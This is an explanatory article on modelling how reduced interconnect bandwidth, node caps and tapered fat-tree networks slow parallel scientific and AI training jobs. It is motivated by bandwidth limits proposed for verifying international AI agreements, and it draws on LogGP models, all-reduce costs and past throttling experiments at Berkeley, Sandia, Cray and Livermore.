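# Estimating the performance loss from reduced interconnect bandwidth

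## How limited bandwidth slows a computation

Large computations run on many processors at once, and those processors have to exchange data as they work. The network that joins them is the interconnect, and its bandwidth is the number of bytes it can carry per second. With less bandwidth, the processors wait longer for one another's data and the job finishes later. Estimating this delay is an old problem in supercomputing, because anyone who buys a large machine has to divide the budget between processors and network. The usual measure is the slowdown, which is the run time with the bandwidth limit divided by the run time without it. A job with a slowdown of 2 takes twice as long.

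Some proposals for international agreements on AI would deliberately restrict interconnect bandwidth. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes arranging the chips in small groups, or pods, with fast links inside each pod and very slow links to the outside, so that a large training run takes, for example, 100 times as long. This relies on the assumption, set out in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, that using a finished model, or inference, needs markedly less traffic than training one. A related idea is to cap the number of machines, or nodes, that may join in one job. Either limit would also apply to weather models, chemistry codes and permitted AI work on the same hardware, so a government considering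 one needs to know how much performance this lawful work would lose.

### Amdahl's law and what it leaves out

The parallel-computing tutorial from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) distinguishes two kinds of scaling. Strong scaling is how run time falls as more machines work on a problem of fixed size. In the perfect case, P processors finish it in 1/P of the time one processor would take. Weak scaling is how run time changes when the problem grows in proportion to the number of machines. In the perfect case, it stays the same. A weather service depends on strong scaling to produce the same forecast sooner, and on weak scaling to cover a larger region in the same time.

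The best-known limit on strong scaling goes back to Gene Amdahl of IBM. Amdahl (1967) observed that data-management housekeeping had taken up about 40% of executed instructions for a decade and that this work seemed sequential by nature. Even if programmers cut it by half or somewhat more, it would hold throughput to between five and seven times the sequential rate. The paper contains no equations. The formula that now carries Amdahl's name, in the form that Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, gave it, is

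speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

where s is the fraction of the work that only one processor can do, p is the fraction that N processors can share, and s + p = 1. As N grows, the speedup approaches 1/s and stops there. A program with 1% serial work runs 91 times faster on 1,024 processors and can never run more than 100 times faster. With 5% serial work the ceiling is 20, whatever the size of the machine.

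Gustafson revisited Amdahl's formula after three applications at Sandia National Laboratories, with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8%, reached speedups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a 1,024-processor machine. Amdahl's formula gives about 110 to 200 for those fractions because it assumes a fixed problem size. People with a bigger machine usually run a bigger problem on it, so the parallel part of the work grows with the number of processors, N, while the serial part hardly grows. Gustafson's scaled speedup is therefore s′ + p′·N, where s′ and p′ are the serial and parallel fractions of the run time measured on the parallel machine. With a serial fraction of 1%, the scaled speedup on 1,024 processors is about 1,014. The two formulas do not conflict, because Amdahl's applies to strong scaling and Gustafson's to weak scaling.

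Neither formula has a term for bandwidth. Both divide the work into a part for one processor and a part for all of them, and assume that sharing the work takes no time, so halving the speed of every link in the machine would not change the predicted speedup. A cap on the number of nodes is easier to model, because N does appear in the formulas. Adding communication time to s would defeat the purpose of a model, because that time depends on the network, the length of the messages and N, so s would have to be measured again for every bandwidth of interest. Culler, Karp and colleagues (1996) made the same criticism of the theory of parallel algorithms in *LogP*. Much of that theory assumed zero communication delay or infinite bandwidth, and algorithms designed on those assumptions performed poorly on real machines.

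### The price of a message

The simplest repair is to price each message separately. Lawlor, in *Parallel Algorithm Design & Performance Analysis*, a set of university lecture notes, gives the standard form. A message of m bytes takes

time = a + b·m

where a is the latency, the fixed time that even an empty message needs, and b is the time per byte, or one divided by the bandwidth. On the gigabit Ethernet of Lawlor's example, a is about 50 microseconds and b is 10 nanoseconds. A 100-byte message takes 51 microseconds, nearly all of it latency. At 5,000 bytes latency and transfer take equal time, and beyond that transfer dominates.

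If the bandwidth is cut tenfold, b rises to 100 nanoseconds. The 100-byte message then takes 60 microseconds, 18% more than before, while a million-byte message goes from 10 milliseconds to 100. The same cap therefore slows communication only modestly in a program that sends many short messages, but nearly tenfold in one that sends long ones. The dividing line between short and long messages is higher on a faster network. At 200 Gb/s and 4 microseconds of latency, which are typical of a current supercomputer, it is about 100,000 bytes.

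The effect of slower messages on a job's total time depends on how much computing the job does. The communication-to-computation ratio is the time a job spends moving data divided by the time it spends computing (Lawlor uses the inverse). In Lawlor's example, ten processors draw an image of a million pixels. Each pixel takes 300 nanoseconds to compute, so each processor computes for 30 milliseconds. It then sends 300,000 bytes, which takes 3.05 milliseconds if the receiver can accept all ten messages at once. The ratio is 0.10. If bandwidth is cut tenfold, sending takes 30.05 milliseconds and the ratio rises to 1.0. The whole job then takes 60.05 milliseconds instead of 33.05, a slowdown of 1.8.

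For n pixels on p processors, with c the time to compute a pixel and three bytes of result for each, the ratio is

communication / computation = (a·p/n + 3b) / c

Under strong scaling, p/n rises and the latency term grows with it, while under weak scaling both p/n and the ratio stay the same. The bandwidth term, 3b/c, does not depend on the number of processors, because every pixel travels once. That independence is peculiar to this job. In a physical simulation on a grid, each processor typically holds a block of the grid and exchanges only the block's surface with its neighbours. Culler and colleagues note that communication then shrinks relative to computing as the surface shrinks relative to the volume. If a three-dimensional grid of fixed size is spread over eight times as many processors, each block becomes half as wide and its ratio of surface to volume doubles. A bandwidth cap therefore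 slows such jobs more the further their users have pushed strong scaling.

Latency plus bytes over bandwidth hides one distinction that matters later, between time on the wire and time in the processor. The LogP model of Culler and colleagues has four parameters: the latency L; the overhead o, during which a processor is busy sending or receiving and can do nothing else; the gap g, the minimum interval between two messages; and the number of processors P. It covers only short messages of fixed size. For a sorting program on up to 512 processors of the CM-5, a supercomputer of the early 1990s, measured times came out 9% above the model's for small amounts of data per processor and 37% above for large ones. Alexandrov, Ionescu and colleagues (1995) added a fifth parameter, the gap per byte G, for machines that move long messages much more efficiently than short ones, and found that the extended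 model, LogGP, predicted both kinds quite accurately on another machine of the period, the Meiko CS-2. Bonato, Rastegari and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers*, write the price of a message under LogGP as

T = L + (m − 1)·G + 2o

The first byte arrives after a latency L, each later byte follows at an interval of G, and the processor at each end is busy for a time o. Capping bandwidth at 1/k of its original value multiplies G by k and does not change L or o. A processor can do other work during L and G, but not during o.

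### The cost of a ring all-reduce

Much of the traffic in AI training and scientific computing consists of collective operations, in which many processors take part at once. The most important for training is the all-reduce, which sums values held by all processors and gives each of them the result. In data-parallel training, each group of chips has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. After each step, an all-reduce sums the corrections to the model from all the groups.

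A common method is to pass the data round a ring. Each of N machines divides its m bytes into N segments. In each round every machine sends one segment to its neighbour, which adds its own values. After N − 1 rounds each machine holds one segment of the finished sum, and in another N − 1 rounds these finished segments travel round the ring until everyone has all of them. That makes 2(N − 1) messages of m/N bytes, one after another. Under LogGP the cost is about

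T_ring = 2(N − 1)·(L + 2o) + 2·(N − 1)/N·m·G

The latency part grows with the number of machines, but the bandwidth part barely does. Each machine sends 1.75m bytes when N is 8 and just under 2m when N is 1,000. No method can improve on this, because Patarasuk and Yuan proved in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* that in any all-reduce of uncompressed, independent values, at least one process has to communicate 2·(N − 1)/N·m bytes. An operator under a bandwidth cap can therefore reduce this traffic only by compressing the data or sending it less often, not by using a better all-reduce algorithm.

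*Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) gives figures for a very slow interconnect. Eight copies of a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, at two bytes each, train over 200 Mb/s links, the speed of a good home connection. In each step, the all-reduce moves 1.75 × 2.4 = 4.2 gigabytes per copy, which takes 168 seconds at 25 megabytes per second. Computation for the same step takes about 0.1 seconds, so the communication-to-computation ratio is about 1,680.

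### Overlap and the threshold bandwidth

Programs often compute while data is in transit, rather than alternating between computing and communicating as assumed so far. Only the exposed communication, the part during which processors wait, then adds to run time. The amount of exposed communication makes a large difference to the predicted effect of a bandwidth cap, but only over a certain range of bandwidths, as a small example shows.

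Suppose one step of a job computes for 0.9 seconds and communicates for 0.1 seconds, and the messages are long enough for latency not to matter. Without overlap, the step takes the sum of the two, 1.0 seconds. With perfect overlap, it takes the longer of the two, 0.9 seconds. A tenfold cut in bandwidth stretches the communication to 1.0 seconds. The step then takes 1.9 seconds without overlap, a slowdown of 1.9, and 1.0 seconds with perfect overlap, a slowdown of 1.11. A hundredfold cut stretches the communication to 10 seconds, and the slowdowns become nearly equal, at 10.9 without overlap and 11.1 with perfect overlap.

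| Cut in bandwidth | Step time, no overlap | Slowdown | Step time, perfect overlap | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0 s | 1.0 | 0.9 s | 1.0 |
| 2-fold | 1.1 s | 1.1 | 0.9 s | 1.0 |
| 5-fold | 1.4 s | 1.4 | 0.9 s | 1.0 |
| 9-fold | 1.8 s | 1.8 | 0.9 s | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 1.9 s | 1.9 | 1.0 s | 1.11 |
| 20-fold | 2.9 s | 2.9 | 2.0 s | 2.2 |
| 100-fold | 10.9 s | 10.9 | 10.0 s | 11.1 |

The disagreement peaks at a ninefold cut, where communication takes as long as computing. The bandwidth at that point is the threshold bandwidth. If a step sends V bytes and computes for C seconds, communication takes V/B seconds at bandwidth B, and setting V/B equal to C gives

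B* = V / C

If each step includes A seconds of latency, the threshold is V/(C − A). In the example, the bandwidth can fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9 before it reaches the threshold. This safe margin under perfect overlap is the inverse of the communication-to-computation ratio. Without overlap, any cut in bandwidth increases run time, and below the threshold communication takes up more than half of the run time.

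The run times predicted with no overlap and with perfect overlap differ by at most a factor of two, because the sum of computation and communication time is never more than twice the larger of them. The difference reaches a factor of two at the threshold, where the two times are equal. Far below the threshold, computation time is negligible, so the predictions nearly agree. For the 1.2-billion-parameter model at 200 Mb/s, perfect overlap gives 168 seconds per step and no overlap gives 168.1. The slowdowns still differ slightly because they are measured from different baselines, 0.9 and 1.0 seconds in the table, and this difference is larger for jobs that already run close to their threshold. A careful model of overlap is therefore unnecessary for estimating the effect of a drastic cap, though building one is most of the work of estimating the effect of a mild cap.

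The threshold B* also rises with computing speed. If the traffic stays the same, chips that compute twice as fast halve C and double B*, so a bandwidth cap that does not slow a job on this year's hardware may slow it on the next generation. For this reason, Bonato and colleagues warn against reading their results, which hold computing speed constant, as predictions for future accelerators.

Real programs lie between the two columns. *OverlapAdvisor* (2026) studies the serving of mixture-of-experts models, in which different chips hold different parts of the network and data must travel to the right part and back. Computing on a portion of data cannot begin until that portion arrives, so execution time falls between full overlap and none, depending on the size of the portions. The cost model for training in *Lagom* (2026) is closer to full overlap. In that model, an overlapped stretch takes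 the total of its communication times when communication is the bottleneck, and the total of its computing times when computing is.

Lawlor's timings, on much older equipment, show that non-blocking calls, which let the processor carry on while a message travels, do not always overlap communication with computation. A tiny message took 52 microseconds and a piece of computation took 104. Run one after the other, they took 176, more than the sum, apparently because the processor and network interfered with each other. With non-blocking calls they took 115, close to perfect overlap. But the same calls saved no time on a long message, the kind that a bandwidth cap delays most. When Lawlor sent one megabyte with a correspondingly longer computation, the machine computed first and communicated afterwards.

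More overlap does not always help. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark built on recorded runs of language models, found that ways of dividing up a model that allow more overlap can also produce more traffic, so the step gets no shorter. The extra traffic would add even more time under a bandwidth cap.

*Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) reports production measurements for five models on 384 to 1,664 GPUs (graphics processors, the usual chips for AI). Communication took up to 20%, 27%, 53%, 43% and 55% of the time of a training iteration. If all the traffic crosses the capped links and none of the communication overlaps with computing, a tenfold bandwidth cut would make an iteration take 2.8 times as long at the lowest of these shares and just under 6 times as long at the highest. If all the communication overlaps with computing, the equivalent figures are 2.0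 and 5.5. The 10% share in the worked example above is low by comparison.

### Why a k-fold cut cannot slow a job more than k-fold

There is a ceiling on the damage that holds whatever the overlap. A parallel run consists of pieces of computing and messages, some of which have to wait for others. Follow any chain of such dependent steps from the start of the run to its end. Its length is C_i + V_i·G, where C_i collects all the computing, latency and overhead along the chain, and V_i is the number of bytes it has to wait for. The run time is the length of the longest chain:

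T(G) = max over all chains i of (C_i + V_i·G)

The example without overlap is a single chain with 0.9 seconds of computing and 0.1 of transfer. With perfect overlap there are two chains, one for each. Now let a cap cut bandwidth k-fold, with k greater than 1, so that G becomes kG. Every chain then has length C_i + k·V_i·G. Since C_i is not negative, this is at most k·(C_i + V_i·G), k times the old length. If no chain grows more than k-fold, the longest one does not either, and

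T(kG) ≤ k·T(G)

The slowdown equals the factor by which bandwidth is cut only if the longest chain before the cut was already entirely data transfer, though other chains may compute at the same time. This happens in the perfect-overlap column of the table between the tenfold and hundredfold cuts, where bandwidth falls by another factor of ten and the step time rises from 1.0 to 10.0 seconds.

The argument assumes that the program and its computing time stay fixed, but the result still holds if a user rewrites the program for the slower network, because a rewrite is only worth using if it runs faster than the old program. The result also holds if latency rises, provided that it rises no more than k-fold. Effects outside the model can invalidate the result. LogGP does not include congestion or the resending of lost packets, so Bonato and colleagues treat their run times as lower bounds. An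 overloaded link that drops packets delivers less than its nominal bandwidth, so k must be based on the bandwidth the job actually receives.

With those provisos, the bound can be used to check published numbers quickly. Bonato and colleagues report that each iteration of a training job for Llama 70B, a language model from Meta, takes nearly 30 times as long at 20 Gb/s as at their stated baseline of 200 Gb/s. In their own model, that tenfold cut in bandwidth can cause at most a tenfold slowdown, so either the figure used a different baseline or it is wrong. The bound also implies that a cap would need to reduce bandwidth at least a hundredfold to make training take 100 times as long, as the proposals intend.

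The same formula gives a weak lower bound on the run time. As a function of G, the run time is the maximum of a set of straight lines, so its graph can only bend upwards. A straight line through measurements at two mild cuts, extended to a severe one, therefore never overestimates the run time, but it can underestimate it badly. In the perfect-overlap column of the table, halving the bandwidth causes no slowdown, so a line through the full-bandwidth and half-bandwidth results predicts none for a hundredfold cut, where the true figure is 11.1. A pilot test with a mild cap is poor evidence about a severe one unless the job had already passed its threshold during the test.

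### Where the cap applies

V and B* are defined only for a particular boundary that the bytes cross, and the proposals choose different boundaries. Modern AI machines have two networks. Bonato and colleagues describe a scale-up network within a server or rack, with more than 600 gigabytes per second of bandwidth and a few hundred nanoseconds of latency, and a scale-out network between servers or racks, with 25 to 200 gigabytes per second per link and microseconds of latency. A cap on the chip's own links affects the scale-up network, where programmers put the heaviest traffic because only that network has enough bandwidth for it. A cap on a machine's network card slows only traffic between machines.

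A cap at the edge of a pod is different because all the chips in the pod share it. How much it slows the computation depends more on the pattern of communication than on its volume. If a ring all-reduce runs through all the chips in one pod before moving to the next, only one link of the ring leaves each pod, so the boundary carries about 2m bytes outwards regardless of the number of chips in the pod. But when every chip has different data for every other chip, as happens in mixture-of-experts models, the traffic over the boundary grows with the number of chips in the pod.

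*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests a switch with two bandwidth settings, a standard one of, say, 400 Gb/s and a restricted one of 1 Mb/s, which is 400,000 times lower. If each of the eight copies of the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter model has its own pod, the threshold is 4.2 gigabytes in 0.1 seconds, or 336 Gb/s. The standard setting is just above this threshold, while at the restricted setting a single all-reduce takes over nine hours.

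*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes both the fixed pod and a looser scheme, in which an adjustable cap limits either the number of chips that may join together or the total bandwidth between them. A cap on total bandwidth would let operators choose between a few chips with fast links and many with slow ones. A cap on the number of chips or machines lowers N but leaves G unchanged. Each machine then has more computing to do on a problem of fixed size, so the job takes longer but usually depends less on the network.

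Estimates for one boundary do not carry over to another. CCL-Bench compared the effect of doubling interconnect bandwidth on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and on GPUs. For small and medium workloads, doubling bandwidth improved step time by up to 100 times more on TPUs than on GPUs. Large training jobs on GPUs benefited more from a wider scale-up network, which puts more chips inside the fast group.

### Time, machine-hours and money

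A slowdown is a ratio of run times, but "loss" can also mean machine-hours per result or money. When bandwidth is capped on an existing machine, run time and machine-hours per result increase by the same factor. A job that takes 1.9 times as long on the same nodes uses 1.9 times as many node-hours, so the machine delivers a little over half as many results in a year.

A cap on node count can increase the time a program takes to produce a result while reducing the processor-hours it uses. According to LLNL's tutorial, an hour on eight processors is eight processor-hours. Its table for Amdahl's law shows that a program with 1% serial work runs 91 times as fast on 1,000 processors as on one, and 50 times as fast on 100. Capping the program at 100 processors instead of 1,000 therefore makes each result take 1.8 times as long but cuts the processor-hours per result by a factor of 5.5. A computing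 centre with a long queue of such jobs would get more of them done, provided that it can run ten side by side.

The cost of a result depends on the slowdown and the cost of a machine-hour, which is lower with a cheaper, slower network. Bonato and colleagues estimate that the network accounts for roughly 20% of the cost of training frontier models. If the same share holds for a machine that has not yet been built, and the cap lets the buyer get a network at half the price, each machine-hour costs 10% less. A slowdown of 1.9 then raises the cost of a result by a factor of 1.71. An operator who has already paid for the faster network saves nothing, so the cost rises by the full factor of 1.9.

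## The Berkeley cluster with adjustable network delays, 1997

The LogGP model describes a network by its latency, the overhead on the processor, the gap between messages and the gap per byte. In *Effects of Communication Latency, Overhead, and Bandwidth in a Cluster Architecture*, Martin, Vahdat and colleagues (1997) describe an early experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, to find out which of these matter most to real programs. They made the fast network of a workstation cluster worse in one respect at a time and measured how much longer a range of parallel programs took.

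*Parallel Computing on the Berkeley NOW*, by Culler, Arpaci-Dusseau and colleagues, describes the Berkeley machine when it had 105 Sun workstations with 167 MHz processors. Myrinet, a commercial network with 160 MB/s switch ports, connected them. Large messages reached only 38 MB/s, mainly because they had to cross a slower connection inside each workstation.

When Martin and colleagues raised overhead from 3 to 103 microseconds, programs on 32 processors ran up to 60 times slower. The programs were also sensitive to the gap between messages, which limits how many messages a machine can send per second. Higher latency and a larger gap per byte slowed them surprisingly little. Later experiments found that bandwidth caps, which change the gap per byte, do more harm to programs that send large messages than these results seem to suggest.

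### A straight line and where it fails

For most of the programs, run time rose in a nearly straight line as overhead increased, and likewise with the gap between messages. LogGP offers a simple reading of such a line. If the busiest processor sends and receives n messages in total, and each costs an extra Δo of processor time, then

T = T₀ + n·Δo

where T₀ is the original run time. A program that runs for 10 seconds and handles 100,000 messages on its busiest processor would need another 10 seconds if each message cost 100 microseconds more, a slowdown of 2. Counting messages is much easier than throttling a network, so this would be a convenient way to predict the effect of any cost per message.

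The largest slowdown does not fit the formula. A 60-fold slowdown from an extra 100 microseconds of overhead per message implies that the program originally took 1.7 microseconds per message handled, including all its computing. Yet the overhead alone was 3 microseconds. A k-fold cut in bandwidth cannot slow a fixed program more than k-fold, and the same limit applies to overhead, which rose by a factor of 103/3, or about 34. The remaining factor of about 1.7 must have some other cause. For example, a program that repeatedly checks whether a lock is free sends more messages the longer it waits. It is also possible that 3 microseconds was an average and that sending, which may have dominated in this program, originally had a lower overhead. If the number of messages did rise, a count made on the fast network would have predicted too small a slowdown.

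The size of the test cluster also matters. In a talk with the same title a few months earlier, Culler (1996) reported slowdowns of up to a factor of 30 on 16 processors for the same extra 100 microseconds, half the worst slowdown on 32 processors. The programs may have changed in between, but a slowdown measured on a small test cluster may not hold on a large machine.

### Changing one parameter at a time

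A delay added to a network is hard to confine to one parameter. León, Maccabe and Brightwell explain in detail how they managed this on another Myrinet cluster in *Instrumenting LogP Parameters in GM* (2002). They modified the message software and the program that runs on the network card.

To raise latency, the researchers put arriving messages in a queue and released each one only after a set delay. To raise overhead, they made each machine's processor run an empty loop before a message left or after it arrived. To raise the gap between messages, they made the network card wait a minimum time between messages. To raise the gap per byte, and so lower bandwidth, they made the card pause after each packet for a time proportional to the packet's length. The card's processor could not divide, so the available bandwidths were powers of two.

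They then measured every parameter after each change, using a test based on *LogP Performance Assessment of Fast Network Interfaces* (Culler, Liu and colleagues, 1995). One machine sends a burst of messages and records the average time per message. In a short burst, this average is the send overhead, because no replies have come back yet. In a long burst, the network fills up and the average settles at the gap. Adding computation between messages uses up the idle time and reveals the receive overhead. Latency is half the round-trip time minus both overheads.

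The measurements for 8-byte messages, in microseconds, show how well the changes stayed apart:

| Change | Latency | Send overhead | Receive overhead | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.7 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 23.9 |
| latency + 100 | 124.9 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| send overhead + 100 | 20.5 | 101.4 | 4.2 | 111.2 |
| receive overhead + 100 | 23.8 | 1.4 | 100.9 | 101.7 |
| send gap set to 100 | unchanged | 1.4 | 4.3 | 100.3 |

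Adding latency or gap did not change the other parameters, though the added latency was 6% more than intended. But adding overhead also raised the gap to over 100 microseconds, because a processor that spends 100 microseconds on each message cannot send or receive messages more often than that. An experiment that adds overhead therefore measures the combined effect of a busier processor and a lower message rate. Receive overhead also raised the measured latency by about a quarter.

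The bandwidth throttle was accurate to within 10%. León and colleagues measured 35 MB/s with the card set to 32 MB/s, and 2.1 MB/s with it set to 2 MB/s. But the card paused only after packets of more than 256 bytes, so the throttle would not have slowed a program that sent only smaller packets, although a real bandwidth cap would delay its messages slightly.

### Larger messages, more need for bandwidth

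In *An MPI Tool to Measure Application Sensitivity to Variation in Communication Parameters* (2003), León, Maccabe and Brightwell applied the apparatus to eight programs on 16 machines. Overhead again had the largest effect, and only one program, a selection algorithm, was very sensitive to latency. Unlike at Berkeley, the gap per byte also mattered a good deal. León and colleagues attribute this to programmers having begun to combine many small messages into one large one, which saves overhead and takes advantage of faster networks. The Berkeley programs used Split-C, a language in which processors share an address space, while the later ones used MPI, the standard library for passing messages.

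A program's tolerance of a bandwidth cap therefore depends on how it is written, and can change within a few years. Tolerance lasts longer when the task inherently requires small messages. Martin and Culler (1999) found that network file servers were quite insensitive to bandwidth because so much of their traffic was small operations on file metadata.

The closest experiment to a pure bandwidth cap used a Cray XT5 supercomputer with 160 machines of 12 cores each. Pedretti, Brightwell and colleagues (2011), in *The Impact of Injection Bandwidth Performance on Application Scalability*, changed the supercomputer's start-up software so that the link between each machine's processors and its network chip ran at a half, a quarter or an eighth of its normal speed. Latency for small messages hardly changed. Actual bandwidth fell only 1.6-fold, 2.7-fold and 5-fold, because at full speed the machines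 had achieved only about 1.7 of the link's nominal 3.2 GB/s, whereas at the lowest setting they achieved 0.35 of 0.4. A rule that sets a cap as a fraction of nominal link speed may similarly reduce actual bandwidth by less than the fraction implies.

PTRANS, a benchmark that transposes a large matrix and mostly moves data, slowed by factors of about 1.25, 2 and 3.8. A straight line through the full-speed and half-speed results would predict a slowdown of 2.7 at the lowest setting, well below the measured 3.8. Extrapolating from a mild test to a severe cap is likely to underestimate the slowdown in this way.

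The error was worse for xNOBEL, a simulation of explosives and other fast-deforming materials. It slowed very little at half and quarter speed but significantly at an eighth, though only on the largest numbers of cores. A straight line through the results at the higher speeds would have predicted almost no slowdown at an eighth. Pedretti and colleagues believe that xNOBEL suddenly lost the ability to overlap communication with computation. RandomAccess, a benchmark that updates memory at random locations, also lost almost nothing until the lowest setting and then slowed sharply. They suspect the cause was its message size, since 8-kilobyte messages may have travelled about equally fast at the three higher settings and much more slowly at the lowest.

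Message size also explains most of the differences between the four full applications. CTH, a shock-physics code with messages of several megabytes, lost performance at a quarter of normal speed and lost more at an eighth. SAGE, a fluid-dynamics code with messages of up to about a megabyte, followed the same pattern but lost less. Charon, which simulates semiconductor devices and sends messages of under a kilobyte on average, was unaffected at every setting. These runs used weak scaling, and the losses could be larger under strong scaling.

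### Latency that was partly overhead

Experiments on newer networks have concentrated on latency. In *Measuring Network Latency Variation Impacts to High Performance Computing Application Performance* (2018), Underwood, Anderson and Apon added delays to InfiniBand, the dominant low-latency network in supercomputing, on eight machines running five standard benchmarks. A constant delay roughly doubled the run time of LU, an equation solver, and hardly affected the others. LU sent the smallest packets, averaging about 130 bytes. When the delay varied from message to message with the same mean, LU took 3.5 times as long and three of the other benchmarks also slowed down. In all five, run time followed the standard deviation of the delay more closely than its mean. Programs often have to wait until every processor has finished a step, so a few very late messages can delay all the processors.

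Underwood and colleagues added the delay in this experiment by making the processor count in a loop before each send. Shen, Schneider and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLAMP* that this also holds up the next send. In LogGP terms, much of the added delay was therefore overhead rather than latency, so the doubling of LU's run time does not contradict the tolerance of latency seen at Berkeley. The comparison between constant and variable delays is still informative, because both added the same processor time per message on average.

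Shen and colleagues built an injector that leaves the sender alone. One thread at the receiver stamps each message with its time of arrival, and another holds it until the delay has passed. They used this to test a model that represents a program as a set of chains of dependent steps. In one of their small examples, the run time in microseconds is

T = max(L + 1.115, 1.5)

Computation hides the message up to a latency L of 0.385 microseconds, so run time stays at 1.5 microseconds. Beyond that, each extra microsecond of latency adds a microsecond of run time. A real program has many such chains, and the slope of run time against latency at any point is the number of messages on the longest chain. Predictions for seven scientific programs were generally within 2% of measured run times. One of the least accurate cases was MILC, a particle-physics code, whose run times on 32 and 64 machines were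 slightly off the predicted curve. Shen and colleagues suggest that MILC uses a type of message whose overhead differs from the overhead they measured.

The programs varied widely in how much extra latency they tolerated. MILC began to slow down at an extra 20 microseconds, while the weather and climate model ICON tolerated more than 650 in one configuration. Both tolerated less latency as more machines shared a problem of fixed size. On 256 machines, ICON tolerated only 11.4 microseconds before losing 5% of its speed when it summed values with a ring all-reduce. It tolerated about four times as much with recursive doubling, in which machines exchange data in pairs and the distance between partners doubles each round. The ring needs 510 messages one after another, while recursive doubling needs only eight rounds.

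Counting bytes instead of messages on each chain gives the earlier formula for bandwidth caps. But Shen and colleagues tested the model only for latency, so its 2% accuracy doesn't show how accurate the formula is for bandwidth caps.

### What an enforcement device would add

A cap set by the speed of the link itself, as on the Cray, changes little except the gap per byte. A separate device at the edge of a pod could change other parameters. If it delays packets but handles many at once, it adds latency, which most of the programs in these experiments tolerated well. If it handles one packet at a time, it adds to the gap. Overhead rises if the machines' own processors have to encrypt or log each message. InfiniBand keeps overhead low by letting programs write to the network card without involving the operating system, and the card sends the message while the processor does other work. A cap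 enforced by software in the operating system would lose this advantage.

Whether such side effects matter depends on the size of the messages and the severity of the cap. A k-fold cut in bandwidth adds (k − 1)·m·G to the time of an m-byte message, while a device with a fixed cost adds δ. The two are equal when

m = δ / ((k − 1)·G)

On a 200 Gb/s link, G is 0.04 nanoseconds per byte. If the device adds 10 microseconds to each message and the cap halves the bandwidth, the device causes more delay than the cap for any message under 250,000 bytes. If the cap cuts bandwidth a thousandfold, this is true only for messages under about 250 bytes. An estimate for a mild cap therefore has to include the device's delay, while an estimate for a drastic cap can usually ignore a fixed delay of this size.

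Even a simple cap can add latency once traffic reaches the limit, because packets then have to queue. Underwood and colleagues found that the mean latency and its variation rose as they loaded their network. They left out their measurements above 80% load because these were too erratic. A link whose cap actually restricts its users would spend much of its time above that load, in a range that LogGP does not describe.

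The Berkeley ranking of the parameters does not hold for GPU training when messages are large. Shen and colleagues note that training large models relies more on bandwidth than on latency. For example, if 256 machines use a ring all-reduce to sum 2.4 gigabytes of corrections, as for the earlier 1.2-billion-parameter model, the transfer takes 0.19 seconds over 200 Gb/s links. An extra 10 microseconds of latency on each of the 510 successive messages adds 5 milliseconds, or under 3%, while halving the bandwidth adds another 0.19 seconds.

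For an all-reduce of 8 kilobytes on the same machines, the transfer itself takes less than a microsecond, so halving the bandwidth barely changes the total time. But if latency rises from 4 to 14 microseconds, the operation takes 7.1 milliseconds instead of 2.0. The Berkeley finding that programs tolerate lower bandwidth still applies to messages this small, though a ring is a poor choice for them.

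Sending large messages does not avoid the slowdown if the device takes time to process each packet. A device that spends 10 microseconds on each 4-kilobyte packet, one at a time, can pass only about 0.4 GB/s, or 3.3 Gb/s. On a 200 Gb/s link, that cuts bandwidth by a factor of 60, even if the official cap is much less strict.

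## Livermore's decision to halve its network, and the later check

The throttling experiments at Berkeley and on the Cray slowed every large message that left a machine. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made a milder cut when it bought Quartz, a cluster of 2,688 machines. Each machine kept its full 100 Gb/s link, but the laboratory paid for only half as many links between groups of machines. Its researchers had studied the likely loss before the purchase, and some of them later returned to the finished cluster to check whether the decision had been right.

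### Fat trees and tapering

Quartz's network is a fat tree. Machines plug into leaf switches at the bottom, leaf switches connect to a second level of switches, and the second level connects to a third. A message to a machine on the same leaf switch crosses only that switch. A message to a distant machine climbs until it reaches a switch above both machines, then descends. *Predicting the Performance Impact of Different Fat-Tree Configurations* (Jain, Bhatele and colleagues, 2017) describes the full version, in which the total bandwidth does not fall from one level to the next. In principle, all the machines can then send to distant machines at full speed at once.

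This capacity is expensive because the upper levels need many switches and optical cables. A tapered fat tree has fewer of both. Each leaf switch on Quartz has 48 ports. A full fat tree would use 24 of them for machines and 24 for upward links, but Livermore used 32 and 16, a taper of 2:1. The 2,688 machines therefore need 84 leaf switches and 1,344 upward links, instead of the 112 switches and 2,688 links a full tree would need.

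Unlike a cap on each machine's own link, a taper slows only the traffic that leaves a leaf switch, and only when there is too much of it. Suppose d machines share a leaf switch, each with a link of bandwidth B. Each machine sends at a fraction u of full speed, and a share x of what it sends goes to other leaf switches. The upward links then have to carry d·u·x·B, and with a taper of t:1 they can carry d·B/t. They become the bottleneck when

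u·x > 1/t

At 2:1, machines sending at full speed reach this limit when more than half their traffic leaves the switch, and at 4:1 when more than a quarter does. A program that uses a fifth of its link bandwidth stays below the limit at either taper if its traffic is steady. Real traffic comes in bursts, and several jobs share the upward links, so the formula gives only a first estimate. Still, it explains why tapering is common. *Scalable and Efficient Intra- and Inter-node Interconnection Networks for Post-Exascale Supercomputers* (2025) notes that realistic scientific workloads rarely saturate a full network.

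### The study behind the purchase

León, Karlin and colleagues (2016) provided the evidence for the choice in *Characterizing Parallel Scientific Applications on Commodity Clusters*. They used cluster usage data, identified a representative set of programs from a US Department of Energy laboratory, and examined how much communication each program needed. To see how the programs responded to a taper, they turned off half the core switches of a working cluster, according to Jain and colleagues. The test therefore included real congestion and real overlap between communication and computing, which is an advantage over a simple cost model, but it works only on hardware that already exists.

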